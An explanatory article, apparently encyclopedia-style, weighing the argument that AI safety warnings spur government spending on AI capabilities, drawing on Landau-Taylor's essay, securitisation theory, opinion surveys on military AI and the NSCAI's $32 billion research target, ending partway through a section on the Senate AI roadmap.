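# When AI safety advocacy increases public spending on AI capabilities

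## The worry that warnings about AI bring money for building it

AI safety advocacy is work to persuade officials or the public that advanced AI carries severe risks and needs a policy response. It includes testimony to legislatures, open letters, street protests and the work of policy institutes. A typical warning claims that AI will be extremely powerful and that it could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The claim about danger depends on the claim about power, since a weak technology could not do that kind of damage. A government that accepts the claim about power but discounts the claim about danger may decide to fund AI development.

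If governments do this often enough and with large enough sums, donations to safety advocacy could speed up the technology that the donors want to slow down or make safer.

### Terms

A capability budget is public money whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely used. It includes civil spending on research grants, public supercomputers and shared data for universities; competitiveness programmes, which help a country's own AI industry keep up with foreign rivals; and defence spending on military AI. A safety budget is public money whose main purpose is to study, test or reduce the dangers of AI. Because the first definition depends on effect and the second on purpose, a single programme can meet both. For example, a government may buy a computing cluster for safety testing that researchers end up using mostly to train larger models.

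The worry is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

Donors who pay for advocacy can estimate its leverage, which is how much public money or policy change each dollar of a grant moved, and what that was worth. Suppose a foundation spends $1 million on a campaign and a legislature then votes $50 million for AI safety research. The naive leverage is 50 to 1. But if the legislature would have voted $40 million anyway, the counterfactual share (the part of the budget that would not have existed without the advocacy) is a fifth, and the leverage drops to 10 to 1. Now suppose the same bill includes $200 million for AI supercomputers, and the campaign's warnings account for a tenth of that. An estimate that counts only the safety money leaves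 out $20 million of capability spending, twice what the campaign added for safety. Whether the grant was a mistake depends on the harm ratio, which is the harm a capability dollar does divided by the good a safety dollar does.

Sign risk is the chance that an effort to reduce harm increases it on balance. This differs from the risk of having no effect, since a campaign that nobody heeds wastes its donors' money but leaves the world as it was. Sign risk also differs from high variance. A campaign that will win either a modest testing programme or an enormous one has very uncertain results, but all of them may be good. A campaign with entirely predictable results can have a sign risk close to 100% if those results are slightly bad on balance. Sign risk is also distinct from displacement, in which a ministry announces new safety money but takes it from an older safety programme, so the total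 stays the same. Displacement can reduce a campaign's benefit to zero, but the benefit becomes negative only if something else happens, such as an increase in capability funding.

### Landau-Taylor's essay

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) states the worry most fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay published in Palladium Magazine that January. "Doomers" is his label for people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and he apologises for its rudeness. He claims that they have spread the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, and that software entrepreneurs who believed them founded the leading AI companies. He says the movement is now using nearly the same strategy to persuade Western governments, through well-funded lobbying groups and members in key posts in Washington and London, and he expects this to lead to more AI development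 too.

Landau-Taylor also says that the movement's leaders knew this could happen. In 2013, as the campaign to raise awareness of AI risk was taking off, he asked two leading Rationalists, members of a community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, why they thought it would help. He also asked whether it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. One of the two then headed Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Landau-Taylor recalls that both already knew the "arms race" argument and granted that making things worse was entirely plausible. He says neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the risks, or seemed very interested in the question.

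This is one man's memory of private conversations, told about twelve years later in a polemic. MIRI (2014), a document from the time, summarises a strategy discussion held in October 2013. The participants included Yudkowsky; Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. The summary lists twelve disagreements, most of them technical, and none is about whether a successful rally might speed up AI. This is consistent with nobody having pressed the question, but a list of disagreements would also omit anything on which everybody agreed.

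Landau-Taylor admits to one error in the 2013 argument. He and others imagined safety-minded researchers racing foreign projects to AGI, on the scale of the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed commercially. The worriers were right about the direction but wrong about the mechanism, and his current forecast about governments moves back towards the international race that didn't happen the first time.

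### DeepMind and OpenAI as precedents

His main evidence is how the AI companies started. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, also reports that Demis Hassabis met Thiel and secured his backing at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel funded. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important Rationalist donor, was another early investor in DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014.

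OpenAI came next, and on Landau-Taylor's account its founding team was explicitly inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence, and more immediately by a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, months before they cofounded OpenAI with others. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time), directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board. In 2021 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left to found Anthropic, citing ideas from the safety movement. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's second-largest donor. Throughout this time, the movement also sent these companies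 talented recruits, which its leaders openly supported from 2015 to 2022.

Several people close to these events partly agree with this verdict. Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI trashed humanity's chances of survival. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, and that this ended up speeding the wider race. He said he never anticipated some of the effects, namely Anthropic's split from OpenAI and its present strength. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 podcast interview that the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen counted the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI among the biggest effects of the movement's concern with AI risk. Berger did not say that Nielsen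 was right or that the effect was clearly bad, but he said he had not seen the movement grapple with it much.

This history may apply only in part to governments, because much of it concerns funding, introductions and recruits. Tallinn's investment and Open Philanthropy's grant were deliberate support for particular companies, and briefing a legislator involves nothing comparable. The narrower claim that talk of AI's power inspired people to build it could apply to governments. Musk's explanation fits that claim only partly, since the motive he gives is Google's dominance in AI. Still, that dominance would hardly have alarmed anyone who thought AI unimportant.

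### The forecast about governments

Landau-Taylor argues that if groups such as the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will respond to AI by "funding and organizing its research and development" for military purposes, rather than regulating it to a halt. He says the government has done this every time in the past hundred years that someone convinced it a powerful new technology was important. He expects Berkeley Rationalists to end up working in military laboratories that openly pursue AGI, "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'" as they did at the companies.

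The essay states that historical rule without exceptions and lists no cases to support it. Recombinant DNA fits the rule badly. When scientists warned in the 1970s about the hazards of splicing genes, the main federal response was a set of safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, which kept funding the research for civilian purposes. Since that funding continued, a forecast about civilian budgets instead of military ones would be easier to defend, and it would trouble safety advocates nearly as much.

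Landau-Taylor also makes two predictions that don't quite match. One is that the advocates will "once again accelerate" AI research. The other is that their regulations would only move the same research, and probably the same researchers, from companies to the government. That move would not necessarily speed up the research unless the government added something the companies lack, such as money, chips, electricity or urgency.

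### Pause campaigns

The worry also applies to campaigns that ask governments to pause the development of more powerful AI. These campaigns have gained ground. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht describes how images of one of the bigger protests to date spread on social media and how Senator Bernie Sanders took up the talking points of committed safety advocates. Leicht opposes a pause because he would rather improve the present course at the margins than find out what happens once barriers to AI no longer depend on what consumers want and find useful. But people who would welcome a pause also worry that warnings about AI bring money for building it.

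When Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about powerful AI, many listeners concluded that nobody should build it, but a few concluded that they should be the ones to build it, and those few were enough to start a race. People who worry about warning governments expect them to divide in the same way, and think most governments have far more power to make things worse than to make them better. Politicians also face pressures that make them less likely to consider the warning carefully.

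Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 people who hear a warning about AI has a 2 per cent chance of deciding to build it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them decides to build is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. This model suits entrepreneurs, because any one of them can start a company. It suits a single legislature less well, because supporters of building AI need a majority. It applies somewhat better between countries, because one large state that decides to race can draw in others.

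None of this settles whether the campaigns should stop. A pause might give researchers a few more years to work out how to control AI, and people who expect disaster within a decade value those years very highly. At least one supporter of a pause has estimated that advocating for one is about as likely to do more harm than good as the reverse.

Other supporters reply that the race among well-funded companies is already so dangerous that governments joining it would add little danger, and might even slow the race by dividing the available talent and hardware. Critics respond that attention to AI can still grow, so more warnings can still bring in more builders, and it would be useful to estimate how many.

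### Replies to the charge

One critic, commenting on a link to Landau-Taylor's essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the movement achieved the opposite of its goals by sparking an arms race. But the commenter disagrees with Landau-Taylor's doubt that delay helps, arguing that a slower pace would leave more time to learn from damaging but survivable accidents.

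A second reply is that the essay misdescribes what policy groups ask for. Few seek a halt. Most want openness about how companies develop AI, more money for safety research, or groundwork for international agreements. This weakens Landau-Taylor's claim that the whole strategy rests on slowing AI down. It does less to answer the worry about budgets, because an adviser who asks only for disclosure rules still has to explain why AI matters enough to need them, and an official can use that explanation to ask the appropriations committee for AI funding.

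Others dispute that the safety movement's early influence was bad. They argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI, and that without the movement the leaders might have been trading firms, or technology companies with no interest in the danger, so it was an improvement that DeepMind and OpenAI led instead. Even if they are right about who builds AI, the movement could also have sped up its development. The argument is also hard to apply to public spending, because a defence ministry that enters the field after a warning is not obviously a more careful builder.

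The broadest reply is that AI would have developed in much the same way whatever the safety movement did. *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machine intelligence a familiar idea long before anyone lobbied a government about it. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build more capable systems. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, with no obvious influence from warnings about extinction.

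Sam Altman's recollections suggest otherwise. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2025) reported. He says people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that he "stalked" Sutskever to recruit him. If so few people took AGI seriously, the small circles that did may have had considerable influence on who started building it and when. However, Altman has some interest in presenting himself as a lonely pioneer, and one company's difficult start shows little about how much later the technology would have arrived without it. Warnings and safety-minded money probably helped create these particular companies, but it is far less clear how much they sped up the development of powerful AI.

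The "anyway" reply also creates a problem for those who use it to defend the movement. If nothing the movement did changed the course of AI, it did no harm, but it is hard to see what good it did either. Sceptics of AI safety draw that conclusion, arguing that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models in any case because customers dislike a black box. A defender who wants to credit the movement with the safety research but not blame it for the race has to show why the research needed the movement and the race did not. This is possible, since companies profit more reliably from capability than from caution.

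### The argument in four premises

Without the history and the polemic, the worry about public spending comes to this:

1. Warnings that AI carries severe risks create support for spending on AI capabilities.
2. That support causes capability budgets that would not otherwise have existed.
3. Those budgets speed up frontier AI.
4. The speed-up does more harm than the advocacy does good.

The conclusion that safety advocacy is harmful on balance depends on all four premises, and each can fail while the others hold. Officials may hear only the danger, or may have wanted more AI before advocates raised the issue. The best evidence for the first premise comes from cases where a warning turns into a matter of national rivalry (strategic framing) or a security threat that seems to justify exceptional measures (securitisation). But a legislature can share the excitement and appropriate nothing, or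 only what it had already planned. Any new money may be too little beside private investment to change the pace of AI development, or may go to university laboratories far from the frontier. Even if it does speed up development, the harm may be smaller than the benefit of the safety research, testing and rules that the same advocacy won.

Every premise is also a matter of degree. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, the advocacy is still worthwhile, but the money it brings to capabilities reduces its benefit, and a leverage estimate that leaves this out is too high.

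The DeepMind and OpenAI history bears on the first premise and, more loosely, on the third, by analogy with private founders. It doesn't bear on the second, because no government budget was involved. Landau-Taylor does not hold the fourth premise himself. He sees no good reason to think AGI is near, and writes that if he did, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decay further. He argues that the advocates fail by their own standard, so anyone who wants to show that the advocates do harm has to defend the fourth premise on other grounds.

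## How a warning about danger becomes a case for spending

The first premise holds only if officials or voters who hear that AI might kill everyone conclude that they need AI of their own in response. The warning seems a poor reason to buy more AI, but the theory of securitisation helps explain how they might reach that conclusion.

### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue, however dangerous, becomes a security issue only when a speaker declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, and an audience accepts the claim. The speaker usually has some authority but needs the audience's consent. Once the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the audience would not normally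 tolerate. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has only attempted to make the issue a security issue.

Max (2025) applies the theory to advanced AI in *High vs. Low AGI*. In one example, American officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether this warning succeeds is still open and depends on European companies, publics and policymakers, who may reject it because of their commercial interests and good experiences with Chinese technology.

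Much public spending needs no securitisation. Buzan and his colleagues placed ordinary politics, which includes budgets, one stage below it. A legislature can vote money for university computing because AI looks useful, without anyone claiming that the nation's survival depends on it. Securitisation matters more for requests that would otherwise look extravagant, such as a crash programme or a secret laboratory.

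Buzan and his colleagues also asked what the speaker says is in danger. Safety advocates usually say that AI endangers humanity, so the obvious exceptional measure is to restrain it. A defence official can make the same claim about AI's power but say that a rival's AI endangers the nation, which makes building AI the obvious measure instead. The advocate can't control which of these threats the audience fears.

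### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

People can also help to securitise AI merely by predicting that governments will do it, as Leicht argued in his March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitise" more loosely than Buzan and his colleagues do. For him, AI becomes more securitised whenever decisions about its development or use move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world.

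Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the safety advocate Dan Hendrycks had published the week before with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defence contract. The paper proposed that the great powers threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI. He was less interested in the plan's merits than in its assumption that security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI.

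In his account, prominent people say that securitisation is coming, and others start talking about security too because they want their own concerns to fit the policy they expect. Money, draft policies and public discussion then move in that direction, and the prediction comes true before anyone has settled whether securitisation is a good idea. His joke, "Quick, rename the safety institute!", came a month after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

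Leicht thinks several groups have reasons to predict that the government will step in soon. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors want contracts. Safety advocates want support from Republicans, who had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might be willing to make a strategic capability safer and more reliable. Advocates might therefore see security language as the way to win them over. Leicht also suspects that some people who make the prediction mean that AI is going to be very important.

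Leicht describes some barriers that count against the prediction. Private investors already fund frontier AI because it leads to products people buy, and competition pushes the companies to keep improving it, so AI does not need government money and direction as the atomic bomb did. He also thought near-term progress in AI was worth much more to the economy than to the armed forces, which need very reliable systems. A government takeover would be expensive and intrusive, and the technology investors in Donald Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian side. If these barriers hold, they also count against Landau-Taylor's forecast.

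Some of this evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that by 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and American air strikes on Iran had reportedly relied on AI to select targets. Securitisation in Leicht's loose sense has clearly advanced since he wrote. But this doesn't show whether predictions of securitisation helped to cause it, and Leicht gives no example of an official who changed course because of such a prediction.

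His reason for caring about the answer is that he thinks securitisation is irreversible, partly because the Pentagon would have "another budget item to cling onto".

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, put more of the blame on safety organisations. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and safety groups have used talk of an arms race and "existential" risks to take over decisions about how much risk is acceptable, and that this has helped speed up military adoption of AI under lower safety standards. The paper is about standards, though, and lower standards don't necessarily mean larger budgets. It also treats the companies and safety groups largely as one camp, so it is hard to tell how much the advocates added to what companies with products to sell were already saying.

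### Three warnings that people run together

People who talk about the dangers of AI often mix three claims: that AI may escape human control, that a race to build it may cause a war, and that a rival may win the race. If AI may escape control, governments have reason to test it, limit it or stop building it. If a race may cause a war, they have reason to negotiate. Only the fear that a rival may win gives them a direct reason to build faster.

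In practice, it is hard to make one claim without supporting another. Anyone who warns that an AI race will end in war is also saying that there is a race, and a listener who cares more about winning than about avoiding war can accept that part and ignore the rest. So it makes sense to examine each claim's effect on opinion separately, as far as the evidence allows.

### Loss of control

Safety advocates mostly make the claim about control, and there is very little direct evidence on how it affects support for spending. Researchers have measured other effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to AI's current harms. In another survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful and hopeful messages about extinction both raised support for regulating AI, and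 the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. People who hear only that AI could be catastrophic seem to want restraint, as the advocates hope.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. If the risk of extinction doesn't move most voters, warnings about it probably won't create a popular movement for AI spending. They could still alarm a few officials, which may be enough to increase spending.

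The most awkward finding for the advocates comes from Jungherr and his co-authors. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much they expected AI to cause job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people who saw more risk would support military AI less.

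The survey found that, among people with similar answers on the other measures, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. The link was, if anything, stronger for the system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some respondents may think that AI is dangerous, that other countries are building it anyway, and that their own country therefore needs it. This would be an example of the first premise. Or a high risk score may just mean that someone thinks AI is important, in both good and bad ways. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

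The survey also can't show that warnings raise support. Respondents received no warning and answered only once, so cause and effect could run the other way. People who approve of military AI may read more about it and so learn more about the risks. A third trait, such as a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale, could also raise both answers. That habit would fit another result that went against the predictions. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10.

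Even if these correlations are causal, a warning could still lower support, because it may change how people see AI's benefits as well as its risks. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support, so a warning that raised perceived risk by one point and lowered perceived benefit by a quarter of a point would change support by 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.45, or about −0.01. The warning would raise support only if it left people's view of the benefits almost unchanged. Some safety advocacy may do this, since advocates often say that AI could cure diseases if it doesn't kill us.

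### An arms race that could end in war

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested warnings about an arms race in a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, published the results in a report, GovAI (2019).

Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in it. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional texts:

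- The nationalist text reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official.
- The war-risk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It quoted Elon Musk on competition for AI as the most likely cause of a third world war.
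- The "common humanity" text gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who spoke of AI's dangers and also of researchers creating AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some American advantages.

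In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risk text decreased agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, and that the other texts did little. It would be easy to read this as a loss of 27 percentage points. The answers in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* show a much smaller change:

| Text | Average score for military investment | Agree | Disagree |
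|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.62 | 49% | 14% |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 48% | 17% |
| War risk | 0.43 | 46% | 20% |
| Common humanity | 0.61 | 50% | 13% |

The war-risk text lowered the average score by about 31 per cent, but the averages leave out people who answered "don't know". Counting each of those answers as the overall average gives a drop of 27 per cent, so the published figure is almost certainly a relative fall in the average score. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

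Even so, the result goes against the first premise. Americans who read that an AI race could end in catastrophe became less keen on paying for the race. This may not be strong evidence, though, because the common humanity text contained the same warning word for word and barely changed the average. Musk's remark about a world war may have caused the drop, or Hawking's hopeful words may have offset the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Three texts and two statements gave six comparisons, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten.

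The nationalist text did not raise support for military investment, but the control group had also just read that China was spending billions on an arms race. If that idea affects people's support, it had probably affected everyone before they reached the questions, so the result doesn't show that rivalry with China is unimportant.

Respondents also did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between wanting to cooperate with China and wanting more military AI was −0.05, so one answer barely predicted the other. In the war-risk group it was −0.12, which is still very weak, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. Persuading people to support arms control therefore does not necessarily persuade them to support spending less on arms.

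### A rival that builds first

Support for military AI rises when people think another country is ahead. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent, according to Axios. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology.

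This question was hypothetical and explicitly mentioned the rival's weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint, reports an experiment with 2,500 Americans. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them. Support also rose among people who learned that allies were developing them, though an ally's weapons are hardly a threat. Some respondents may have thought that if everyone else was developing these weapons, their own country should too. Learning about other countries' weapons did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, which again suggests that people see no conflict between developing such weapons and cooperating to limit them.

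Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than on its capabilities. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support did not differ significantly between use against a terrorist group and use against an aggressive state.

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI outside military matters, though how many depends on how pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. In June 2026, 43 per cent of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* called it extremely or very important, 34 per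 cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Pew also found that 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Safety advocates therefore don't need to tell many Americans that a rival is winning, because they already believe it.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND interprets this to mean that many of them see an opportunity they don't want to miss. This agrees with the survey by Jungherr and his co-authors, in which belief in AI's benefits was by far the strongest predictor of support for military AI. If that interpretation is right, the people who do most to create support for AI spending are probably those who say how useful AI is, which companies do far more often than safety advocates.

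### Safety or the lead

When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, they tend to choose safety. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant losing the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even on those terms. But in the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

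Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found much the same with a stronger method. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference held for AI in warfare as well as in workplaces and policing, and it was stronger among people who thought AI was risky.

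This seems to conflict with the finding that people who see more risk also support military AI more. The results may differ because Lundgren and Tallberg made people trade safety against innovation, whereas Jungherr and his co-authors asked about each military use separately, without any trade-off. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can, without contradiction, want strict rules for everyone and good weapons for their own side.

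Even a cautious policy on AI weapons can require public spending on AI capabilities. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey by the Washington think tank ITIF, found that only 21 per cent of respondents supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. The most popular position, held by 49 per cent, was to research them without deploying them. A defence ministry that adopted this position would still have to fund the research.

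### From opinion to appropriations

Legislators influence budgets more than the public does, and the best experiment on them is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

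*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured whether legislators' offices responded to emails about AI by clicking on links or by signing up for and attending a webinar. Emails with stories raised this engagement by 34 per cent over a basic email, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 per cent. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, regardless of party.

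This is mildly good news for safety advocates because it suggests they can get a legislator's attention without bringing up China. They may therefore have less reason to give in to the temptation Leicht describes. However, a wrongful arrest is a very different harm from human extinction, and getting a legislator to click is much easier than winning their vote. State legislators also have no say over the Pentagon's budget. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on members of Congress that measures a spending decision.

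The surveys are even less connected to budget decisions. Respondents were not asked to accept higher taxes, or cuts elsewhere, in return for American leadership in AI. Policy also does not follow what people tell pollsters. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the major powers' approaches to AI, the American one, which emphasises innovation and the market, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. They also found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others, and legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group. Public willingness to match China's weapons may therefore not produce a weapons programme, just as a clear public preference for safety has not produced a policy that puts safety first.

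Officials who accept that a rival may win can respond by relaxing rules, which requires no appropriation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians of both parties use the race with China as a reason to keep regulation light. A capability budget, by contrast, needs someone to write a programme into a bill, a committee to find the money, and a majority to vote for it. At each stage, people may have reasons to support or oppose it that are unrelated to any warning. To find out whether a warning affected spending, researchers have to follow particular budgets through those stages.

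## American civil research budgets: the 32-billion-dollar target and the National AI Research Resource

American civil research funding is a good test of the second premise, that warnings lead to capability budgets that would not otherwise exist. In 2021 a national security commission proposed that the United States spend $32 billion a year on civil AI research. In 2024 four senators repeated the figure after spending a year hearing about both the promise and the dangers of AI.

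### The commission's target

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and told it to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The other thirteen members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google, companies that stood to gain if the government bought more computing.

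The target comes from *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, which is close to what the government spends on biomedical research. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commission also wanted much more spending on military AI research.

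Their reasons had little to do with AI escaping human control. Professors were leaving for industry, start-ups could not afford to train large models, and companies were steering research towards a narrow set of methods. More than 90 per cent of new jobs in America's innovation industries had gone to five coastal cities. China's government was directing its own AI programme, and the commissioners thought America lacked urgency.

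Schmidt and Work did argue from danger in their foreword. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reports that they expected AI to become more threatening and wanted the country to spend heavily to stay ahead, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. But they were a former technology executive and a former defence official, and they feared that a rival might win.

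Congress had also begun to spend more on AI before the commission finished. Under a law enacted on 1 January 2021, it planned a little over $1 billion a year for AI at three civilian agencies, as Peterson notes. Congress had just allowed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to spend twice as much on AI as it had in fiscal 2019.

### Jason Matheny's seat

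One commissioner had a long record of worrying about human extinction. Jason Matheny published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007 and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He later ran IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about AI risk. As a commissioner, he helped to recommend a thirty-fold increase in funding for civil AI research.

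That is weak evidence that safety advocacy produced the target. Matheny held one of fifteen seats, and a former director of IARPA was a natural choice for a commission on AI and national security, regardless of who funded his think tank. Congress had already given the commission the job of advancing AI. Schmidt and Work wanted to spend even more than the commission recommended, and the members from industry had no obvious reason to oppose higher spending.

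Matheny's role is also a poor example of a warning that backfires, because nobody misunderstood him. If he supported the target, he may have thought that the United States would handle AI more carefully than China, or that public research would be safer than corporate research. Critics can reasonably question that judgment, but they would be objecting to what some people in the safety movement want. An adviser can want more AI research without warning anyone about extinction.

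### The Senate roadmap

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, the statement added to the urgency in Congress. At the time, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was forming the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. In the introduction to its policy roadmap, published in May 2024, the group listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought its members together, along with lost jobs, legal uncertainty and changes in national security. It also listed AI's benefits to science, medicine and the economy.

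The senators then held nine closed meetings with more than 150 experts. Their summaries show that the $32 billion figure came in at the October 2023 meeting on innovation. According to the working group, everyone there agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended, which was $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The 21 participants included Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director and by then ran Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, and the investor Marc Andreessen, a fierce critic of AI safety advocates. In *Statement of Rafael Reif, President Emeritus, MIT*, Reif (2023) asked for more public research money to protect American competitiveness and security.

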